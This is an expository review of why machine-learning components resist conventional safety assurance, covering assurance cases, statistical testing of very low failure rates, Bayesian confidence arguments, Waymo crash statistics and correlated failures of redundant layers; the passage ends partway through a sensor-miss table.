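# Limits of Algorithmic Assurance for AI in Safety-Critical Systems

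## What assurance means in a safety-critical system, and how AI upsets it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, hospital ventilators, train brakes and self-driving cars. Engineers now put machine learning into some of these systems, mostly because it can do things that ordinary software does badly, such as recognising a cyclist in the rain. Nobody can inspect a learned component the way a programmer inspects code, so engineers often surround it with other algorithms meant to make it safe.

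*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses at length a car with two controllers. Neural networks interpret the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and choose the steering and speed. A separate emergency brake, built from conventional software with simple rules, stops the car when it is about to hit something. A clean driving record helps justify trust in the car, but no feasible amount of test driving can establish accident rates as low as the public expects. The brake is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, but it deals with only part of the danger. In tests by the American Automobile Association, the emergency brakes now on sale helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. Trusting the whole car therefore still requires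 some justification for trusting the neural networks, or much better protections around them.

### Hazards, faults and assurance cases

Engineers give the words hazard, fault, error and failure precise meanings. A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptable risk of leading to harm, such as a pedestrian in the path of a moving car. A fault is a broken part or a design mistake that produces an error, which is a wrong value in the system's internal state. If nothing corrects the error in time, the result is a failure, meaning that the system departs from the behaviour that people specified or could reasonably expect.

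A fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018 shows how a fault leads to an error and then a failure. A self-driving Uber car detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it struck her. In that time its software labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle once more. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established where she was going. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to a particularly poor method of combining the sensors. Strictly, that method was the fault, the unstable label was the error, and the failure was that the car drove on.

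Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will fail dangerously no more often than a stated limit. The limit separates assurance from ordinary improvement. A team can make its network far more reliable and still have no assurance if nobody has given good reasons to believe that its rate of dangerous failure is below any particular limit.

Engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, also called a safety case. It starts from one top claim, for instance that the car will hit a pedestrian no more than once in a given number of hours on certain roads. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones (the car detects pedestrians early enough, the brakes respond in time) until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result or an analysis. The top claim always concerns a whole system in a particular setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point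 out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself.

### How engineers assure conventional software

The work begins before any code exists, with a hazard analysis. A team considers how the planned system could lead to harm, often using stock questions such as what happens if an output is late, wrong or missing. The team changes the design to remove or reduce each hazard, then repeats the analysis because remedies bring hazards of their own. A fire suppression system, for instance, can itself fail. This process produces the safety requirements, which describe effects in the world, such as that an autopilot must hold the aircraft within a certain range of its set altitude. A specification then defines how the system will behave to meet the requirements. The architecture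 divides the system into parts, and good practice keeps the critical parts few, simple and isolated from the rest.

Three checks follow, which Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, correctness and innocuity.

- Intent: the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements.
- Correctness: the finished implementation does what the specification lays down.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that no requirement called for has no unacceptable effect.

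The names come from a working group that grew out of FAA workshops. Holloway gives the group's definitions in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. His definition of intent includes what stakeholders want from the system, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat separately as validation of the requirements. The ideas are older than the names, and Daw and Holloway find the same three in the standards for cars, railways and medical devices in *From Skepticism to Understanding*.

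All three checks draw on knowledge of how the software works. To check intent, engineers need a specification exact enough to reason about, and they need to know how the parts divide up the job. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls such a specification "actionable" and gives the standard form, in which ψ stands for the starting conditions and φ for the required result. A program is correct if, whenever it runs with ψ true, it finishes in a state where φ is true. Anyone who can write down φ can also work out what counts as misbehaviour.

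Showing correctness takes more detailed knowledge. Engineers trace each requirement through the design and into the code. For the most critical aviation software, they also run tests that exercise every possible outcome of each decision in the program and of each condition within a decision. To keep this manageable, programmers avoid convenient techniques whose use of time or memory is hard to predict. To show innocuity, engineers trace the code back to the requirements and look for code that no requirement calls for. For example, a program that needs two trigonometric functions may include an entire mathematics library, and someone has to show that the unused code can do no harm.

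Conventional assurance is slow, expensive and not very sophisticated, consisting mainly of code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. It has also worked well. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its safety requirements. The accidents trace back to the requirements themselves. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the manufacturer had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Conventional assurance is therefore better at checking software against requirements than at determining what to require, and machine learning does the most damage to the checking.

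### Why a neural network escapes the checks

Nobody writes a neural network's rules; in Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm". A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until its outputs on a set of examples come close to the right answers. Developers hope the network will do equally well on new inputs of the same kind.

Intent is the first check that AI weakens, because there is so little to check against. Goodloe gives the example of a classifier for pictures of birds. Its builders may have gigabytes of labelled photographs but no way to write down what a hummingbird is, so in practice the examples serve as the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a US expert committee, concludes that the specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect every possible camera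 image paired with every possible lidar reading. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two known ones will get an answer between theirs. Networks can violate this assumption badly. The committee reproduces a well-known case in which a change too slight for a person to see led an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich.

Correctness is also hard to test, because without a specification, testers have no independent way to say what the right output is for an unlabelled input. The coverage measures don't carry over either. A network's code contains very little branching, and an engineer can find test inputs that activate every neuron yet learn almost nothing. High scores can also mislead. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. Test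 photographs with the same bias would not have exposed this flaw.

Innocuity is hard to show because nobody can say which parts of a network implement which requirement. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA-sponsored study, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) tried all three checks on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. ("DAL A" is the most demanding level of rigour in civil aviation.) The network, tiny by current standards, takes an image shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels and returns the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. The lowest-level requirement on the network became a requirement that its training data include every known variation that could affect the output. Even after training on images from all conditions, the network's squared error at night was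 four to six times its squared error in the morning, in the afternoon or under cloud.

For innocuity, the team took what it called a conservative approach and stopped relying on the network's internals. Engineers list the ways the learned component could contribute to an accident and must address each one with a requirement on either the component or the equipment downstream. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure when three redundant perception units disagree for ten cycles in a row. This approach is reasonable, but the argument now depends on the list being complete, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove. In an earlier, less critical case, a network monitoring the health of an aircraft battery, Daw and Holloway report that the data were not representative enough to demonstrate intent or correctness fully, though innocuity could be established.

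These problems depend on what a neural network is used for, not on neural networks as such. Goodloe gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, which engineers already know how to build conventionally. They can therefore state what a learned version should do, and test it or check it in flight. Assurance is harder for functions, especially perception, where people turned to machine learning because they could not write the specification.

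The National Academies committee compares the 5 percent error rate that counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below one in a billion that safety standards envisage for critical subsystems. It considers the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because mislabelling one photograph need not cause a crash and a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames. But those frames are not independent attempts, as the Uber case shows, and the gap is so large that most of it would remain even after a generous correction.

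The committee's main finding concerns the divide between machine learning researchers and safety engineers as much as it concerns mathematics. Machine learning researchers like methods that work across many environments, and they often define an environment only by the data they have. Safety engineers start by defining the operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and users for which a system is approved. The two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and the committee found minimal interaction between them.

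### The layers added in response

Developers have tried to compensate for this missing knowledge with assurance layers, which are components, tools or procedures added to an AI component to justify or enforce its safety. Redundancy means running several sensors or models in the hope that they will not all be wrong at the same time. A monitor checks the AI or the system while it runs and triggers a safe response when needed, often by handing control to a simpler backup controller. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike those in the training data.

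Other layers are used before the system goes into service or between versions. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a stated property for every input in a given set, for instance that no slight change to a particular image will alter its label. An AI checker is another model that judges the first one's output or helps write the safety argument. An update pipeline collects new data, retrains the model and tests the new version automatically before release. The National Academies committee considers a loop of this kind necessary wherever a system will keep encountering things its designers never saw.

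### Safe AI, or safe use of AI

Engineers disagree about which part of a system the safety argument should mainly depend on. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, named the two positions. The "safe AI" camp seeks to assure the learned component itself, while the "safe use of AI" camp treats that component as untrusted and assures the system around it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum between the two, and most real designs fall somewhere along it.

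People working on safe AI accept that a neural network will never have a conventional specification, and they try to build a substitute. In one method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), developers work through six stages and gather evidence for the safety case as they build the component. The National Academies committee favours dividing the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, setting data requirements and accuracy targets for each, and having a separate team verify the system with its own data. A more ambitious programme, "Guaranteed Safe AI", would combine a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier to give quantitative guarantees. Bloomfield and Rushby object that it covers only three of the eight steps in critical-systems engineering. It leaves out hazard analysis and validation of the requirements, which are the steps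 where aviation has gone wrong.

The case for safe use starts from architecture. Winther and Fredriksen observe that in a car with a dependable collision-avoidance function, a learned cruise control can misbehave without endangering anyone. It will trigger the safety function too often, but that is a nuisance rather than a danger and so needs much less rigorous evidence. The AI can even keep learning in service, because the safety argument does not depend on what it learns. They also think the pursuit of safe AI partly defeats itself, because the constraints that make a model easier to assure also limit what it can do, and adequate safety is still hard to demonstrate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy "intrinsically difficult" and say they typically provide little credible assurance.

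The dispute depends largely on whether the protective layer can do its job without AI. Sometimes it can. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. For cars, Winther and Fredriksen believe that lidar or radar with simple rules is enough to avoid collisions, and that a cable under the road surface could keep a car in its lane. The cable would suit a shuttle on a fixed route far better than a car that may go anywhere. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer safe use, but they doubt that simple guards are enough for cars, because such guards miss some hazards and brake abruptly for others. A guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently, but better perception currently requires machine learning, and the guard would then need the kind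 of assurance that the architecture was meant to avoid. They therefore conclude that systems like cars need both approaches. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for aviation, recommending new AI-specific standards and further research on real-time monitoring.

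## How much evidence a very low failure rate requires

### Where the targets come from

In commercial aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Regulators want such failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the required failure rate from the number and length of flights. Aeroplanes of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the rate must be no higher than about one in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

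American roads see about 40,000 deaths a year, and a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A self-driving car ten times safer than that would have about one per billion miles, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at an average of 30 miles per hour. That is thirty times looser than the aviation figure, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept it. They cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who noted that Germany has some 3,200 traffic deaths a year and thought that even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. If the cars have to be a hundred or a thousand times safer than human drivers, the target falls to between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is close to the aviation figure. There is little tolerance for accidents involving driverless cars. The robotaxi company Cruise lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after a human-driven car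 threw a pedestrian under one of its cars, which then dragged the victim for several yards, although Cruise's poor initial response probably contributed.

### Testing without a failure

The most direct way to show that a system meets such a target is to run it for a long time and see no failures. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each hour is independent of the others, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). The tester wants a run so long that a system worse than the limit L would probably have failed along the way. Giving such a system at most a 5% chance of getting through means setting e^(−Lt) = 0.05, so that

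t = ln(20) / L ≈ 3 / L

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is about 3 × 10⁹ hours.

| Limit (failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One copy, running nonstop | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3/L to about 4.7/L. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" describes how likely the test was to expose a bad system. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system is good, which would depend on how likely that was before the test.

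Two papers from 1993, one by Littlewood and Strigini in London and the other by Butler and Finelli at NASA, made the problem widely known. They argued separately that no feasible amount of testing can establish failure rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini also considered what a record without failures predicts. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. A billion hours of testing without failure would therefore give only a 50% chance of a second billion hours without failure.

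Butler and Finelli showed that developers cannot avoid the testing needed to establish a very low failure rate by running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming this at such low rates requires the same testing. Extrapolating from a trend does not work either. Companies that test self-driving cars record how often a human driver has to take over, and they can fit a curve to the improvement. Zhao and colleagues consider such curves useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions. Crashes are rarer than takeovers, and a fall in takeovers need not bring an equal fall in crashes.

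The formula also holds only if the test is good. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must draw their cases at random from the conditions of real use, in the right proportions, and must judge every outcome correctly. Testers must also rule out effects that build up over time, such as a program accumulating bad data. This is hard even at 10⁻³, where the number of test hours needed is feasible.

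### What prior confidence buys

Engineers relied on what they knew about the design of airliner software to approve it without first running it for 340,000 years. A test with no failures justifies more confidence when there are already good reasons to expect that result.

Suppose analysis leaves engineers 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous fault at all. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines this belief with test results while assuming as little else as possible. It assigns the 95% to a failure rate of zero. Nobody knows the rate λ in the remaining 5%, so the method uses whichever value makes the prediction worst. After n clean hours, the chance of m more is

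(0.95 + 0.05·e^(−λ(n+m))) / (0.95 + 0.05·e^(−λn))

When m equals n, this never falls below about 98.7%, whatever λ is. Even when m is ten times n, it never falls below about 96.4%, so Bloomfield and Rushby treat n clean hours as good evidence for another 10n. But most of that figure comes from the confidence held before the test. If the prior confidence is 50%, the minimum for ten times the test period drops to about 60%, and if it is 10%, the minimum drops to about 16%.

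Zhao and colleagues adapted CBI to self-driving cars, for which a failure rate of exactly zero is implausible because tyres and engines fail too. Their assessor has some confidence θ that the car meets an ambitious engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it at least stays within a looser limit p. In the worst case, all the remaining doubt sits just above p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If nobody dies during the test, the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is approximately

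n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 0.95 to 0.05. For p they took the death rate of American drivers in 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and for ε a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 69 million deathless miles to conclude that the car is as safe as a human driver. One who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical formula, which ignores prior beliefs, gives 275 million.

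Even with this discount for prior confidence, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a failure rate below ε, because the assessor had no grounds for believing anything stronger to begin with. The discount also disappears quickly once somebody dies. To support a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, the 90% confident assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, more than three times what a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior requires. Less demanding uses need far less evidence. If a farm or factory vehicle must fail less than once in a thousand miles, and its makers are 90% confident that it fails less than once in ten thousand, fewer than a thousand failure-free miles are enough.

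Bootstrapping extends the evidence further by using each period of safe operation to justify the next. A system needs to survive a billion hours over its whole life, but in its first year only a few copies will be in service, for perhaps 100,000 hours in total. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing can support that first year. If the year passes without failure, its record supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Bishop and colleagues worked this out formally for self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the result as a staged deployment that limits early risk while experience tightens the predictions. The underlying mathematics is still developing, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad,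 2025) derives further worst-case predictions of failure-free operation.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, and points out that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby, who report his criticism, agree that early users face more risk but consider this ethically acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable and operators use experience to reduce it. They also cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby defend it only on that condition, without which the first customers would be used to test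 whether the system is safe.

### Why a neural network struggles to earn the prior

Zhao and colleagues would base the initial confidence on the fraction of earlier systems that passed the same kind of verification and turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Conventional safety software has decades of such history, but neural networks have very little. The hypothesis of no faults is also false for most perception networks, since they make measurable errors on ordinary inputs. The runway network whose errors grew at night is one example. An assessor therefore needs confidence that these errors almost never combine into an accident, which inspecting the network does not provide.

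Attempts to quantify a network's reliability produce more modest results. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) studied a network of about 100 layers that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. They described the network's likely error using Gaussian process regression, which gives a probability distribution instead of a single value. Such a distribution can help estimate the chance that the aircraft strays too far to one side, or decide when another controller should take over. But Asaadi, Denney and Pai acknowledge that networks also meet conditions unlike their training data, and they expect each application to need its own solution. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating failure probabilities separately for each kind of driving situation, partly because demonstrating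 safety by mileage alone is infeasible for rare catastrophes. This makes better use of the data, though somebody still has to justify the list of situations.

In the car example, Zhao and colleagues imagine that the 90% confidence comes mainly from a relatively simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor who uses that figure is expressing confidence in the subsystem, so the figure is only as good as the subsystem's coverage of the hazards. The emergency brakes that did nothing against sideways collisions suggest how incomplete that coverage can be.

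### Doubt about the argument itself

A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ holds only if the argument for it is right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument rests on a false assumption, and that in this case the system would fail once in a thousand hours. The overall chance of failure in a given hour is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

which is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Strengthening the main argument barely helps. If better analysis reduced the first rate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. To bring the second term down to 10⁻⁹, the doubt itself would have to shrink to one in a million, and few engineers could honestly claim that much certainty about a long argument. The 737 MAX had passed certification despite the unaddressed hazard of a single faulty sensor.

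Testing can partly offset the 1% doubt. A system that fails once in a thousand hours has only about one chance in 22,000 of running for 10,000 hours without failing, while one that fails once in 10,000 hours would pass the same test more than a third of the time. Assuming the worst possible failure rate, the 1% doubt contributes about 0.01/(e·n) to the overall failure rate after n hours without a failure, where e is about 2.718. That contribution is 4 × 10⁻⁷ after 10,000 hours, and it takes nearly 4 million hours to fall to 10⁻⁹, roughly a thousandth of the time that testing alone would require.

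More testing helps only if the tests can expose the false assumption. If the false assumption is that the test roads resemble the roads where people will use the car, more failure-free hours on the test roads do not reduce the doubt, and the cap stays at 10⁻⁵.

This cap is easy to miss because a system can have a 99% chance of meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit and still have an average failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues warn against moving carelessly between these two kinds of claim. Assumptions that are cautious for one may not be cautious for the other, and confusing the two claims leads to unjustified optimism.

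### What 271 million driverless miles show

Through June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the crashes it must report to the federal government with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. The mileage is ample for comparing injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. Allowing for chance variation in the count of 180, the reduction is still between about 79% and 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. Even allowing for chance variation in so small a number, the reduction is around 85% or more.

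Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles in four cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more someone ran into it from another direction or while it was moving. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious, for instance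 stopping in a bad place.

The comparison calls for some caution because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, the cities get little or no snow, and the benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo also pools miles from many software versions, and it is unclear how far old miles count as evidence about new software. The injury figure relies on an adjustment for crashes that human drivers never report, but the airbag figure does not, and it also shows an 82% reduction. Only a very large bias could account for a fivefold difference, so the evidence that these cars injure fewer people on these streets is strong.

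The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. The classical formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show parity with human drivers, which is slightly more than Waymo's cars had driven. They had also been in at least two fatal crashes, whoever was at fault. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. A newspaper report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes another from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car struck him and fled. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than a tenth of the national rate to about two and a half times it.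 The comparison is rough, because the national rate counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles for a significant one.

Waymo has reasons to expect fewer deaths. Its cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or texting, which removes some of the main causes of fatal crashes. In a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The sharp fall in serious injuries also suggests that deaths will fall. In CBI, these are grounds for a favourable prior. They depend on the assumption that deaths will fall roughly as much as injuries, and three serious crashes are too few to check it. Driverless cars might have a rare kind of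 failure that human drivers do not, such as misreading a pedestrian at speed, and it could be fatal in most cases.

By the classical formula, showing that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers would require about 27.5 billion miles without a death. Waymo drove roughly 175 million miles in the year to June 2026, so at that pace it would need more than 150 years. A growing fleet would cover the distance much sooner, but not without deaths, because other people will keep crashing into robotaxis and some of them will die. Assessors would have to decide which of those deaths count against the car, and the formula has no rule for this.

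## Why independent-looking layers fail together

Nobody can test a single system down to a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹, so engineers may try to reach that rate by combining two parts that they can test. Suppose an AI and a separate safety layer each fail once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. If the two fail independently and harm occurs only when both fail, harm occurs once in 100 million demands. Testing each layer takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, while testing the pair directly would take 300 million.

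Developers of self-driving cars have relied on this argument. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposed that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, partly because each would then be simpler to validate. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. It multiplies the two subsystems' chances of missing a critical object to get the chance that both miss it. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) calculated that if each subsystem in such a design makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, the pair should make one once in 100 million hours, and that 100 cars could check each subsystem within a few months.

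### What the multiplication assumes

The chance that layers A and B both fail is the chance that A fails, multiplied by the chance that B fails on demands where A fails. The product rule replaces the second number with B's failure rate across all demands. For the rule to be correct in the example, B would have to fail on only one in 10,000 of the demands where A had already failed.

To check that, testers would have to see B cope with about 30,000 of A's failures. Since A fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting that many takes 300 million demands, exactly as many as testing the pair directly. A smaller check is feasible. If B copes with 30 of A's failures in a row, testers can be 95% confident that B fails on no more than a tenth of A's failures. This takes 300,000 demands and supports a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but testing the pair directly with the same number of demands would support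 the same rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it as an axiom.

Redundancy came from hardware, where it has been very successful. Engineers generally accept that parts which wear out physically fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA report, points out that this is not automatically true of software, which fails because of design mistakes.

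A common-cause failure occurs when one condition defeats two or more layers at once. Often the layers share a component. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) mentions a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus uses diverse software in its flight controls, but the flawed algorithm that filtered spikes out of the aircraft's angle-of-attack data had no diverse backup. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, some proposed safety layers for cars have a similar weakness. These layers check the AI's planned actions against the same model of the surroundings that the AI uses, so if the perception system misses a pedestrian, the safety layer does too.

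Engineers can look for shared components and remove them. But layers that share no components can also fail together.

### Hard demands

Eckhardt and Lee explained this with a probability model in 1985. Each demand x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a layer would fail on x if someone picked it at random from all the layers that development teams might have built. On any one demand, two separately built layers fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

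P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single layer, so the first term is the product rule. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty differs between demands. It is zero only if all demands are equally hard. Otherwise, if A fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, so B is more likely to fail too.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard, each layer fails on those with probability θ = 0.1, and no layer ever fails on the rest. A single layer then fails once in 1,000 demands. The product rule predicts that two layers will fail together once in a million demands, but the model gives 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000. The second layer can only help on hard demands, and it fails on one in ten of those, so it reduces failures tenfold instead of a thousandfold. A third layer would reduce them tenfold again. The layers' separate test records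 can't reveal this, because they would show one failure per thousand demands however the difficulty was spread.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to layers that developers build in different ways, each with its own difficulty function. The extra term becomes the covariance Cov(θ_A, θ_B), which is large when the same demands are hard for both layers and negative when demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, suppose that 1% of demands are hard for each layer, but not necessarily the same 1%. With no overlap, the two never fail together. If the overlap is what chance would produce, the product rule is exactly right. If a fifth of the demands that are hard for A are also hard for B, the joint rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times the product. Diverse layers can therefore, in principle, fail together less often than independent ones, but only if engineers know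 which demands are hard for each layer.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. The method's advocates expected the versions to make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that they would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs,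 which they estimated corresponded to about twenty years of real use, and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Some pairs had far more closely linked failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, from California, failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall.

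Some of the students made the same subtle mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. But many of the joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The same inputs caused trouble for different reasons, much as the idea of a hard demand would suggest.

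Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the experiment, as did several of his former students. They called it a casual classroom exercise that was too small and had inadequate testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language, and only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical.

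In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that a voter compares outputs, so what matters is how often versions fail together, whether or not their faults are identical, and that the UCLA study had not tested for this. The study's 64-page specification had also fixed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Their best evidence was the NASA experiment, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. Its results also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the NASA team.

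Two experiments showed that separate development does not by itself make failures independent, so anyone who multiplies failure rates needs evidence that failures are independent in the particular system. The critics were right that small programs written by students cannot show how strong the dependence would be in an airliner, and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the program they tested.

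### Models and sensors that miss the same things

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in N-version programming now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. For safety-critical AI, it matters more whether learned components make the same mistakes.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined the proposal to test redundant networks separately and multiply their failure rates. On simple classification tasks, the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation of nearly 0.60. If two networks each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). If a correlation of 0.60 also held at p = 10⁻⁴, the joint failure rate would be about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the second network would prevent only 40% of the first one's failures. The correlation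 could be quite different for such rare failures, but measuring it would require the testing that adding a second network was meant to avoid.

Different sensors should do better, since a camera and a lidar rely on different physics. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which of them found each of the 187,544 labelled objects. Their counts allow the joint misses to be compared with the product rule.

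| Distance from the car | Camera detector misses | Lidar detector misses | Both miss, by the product rule | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
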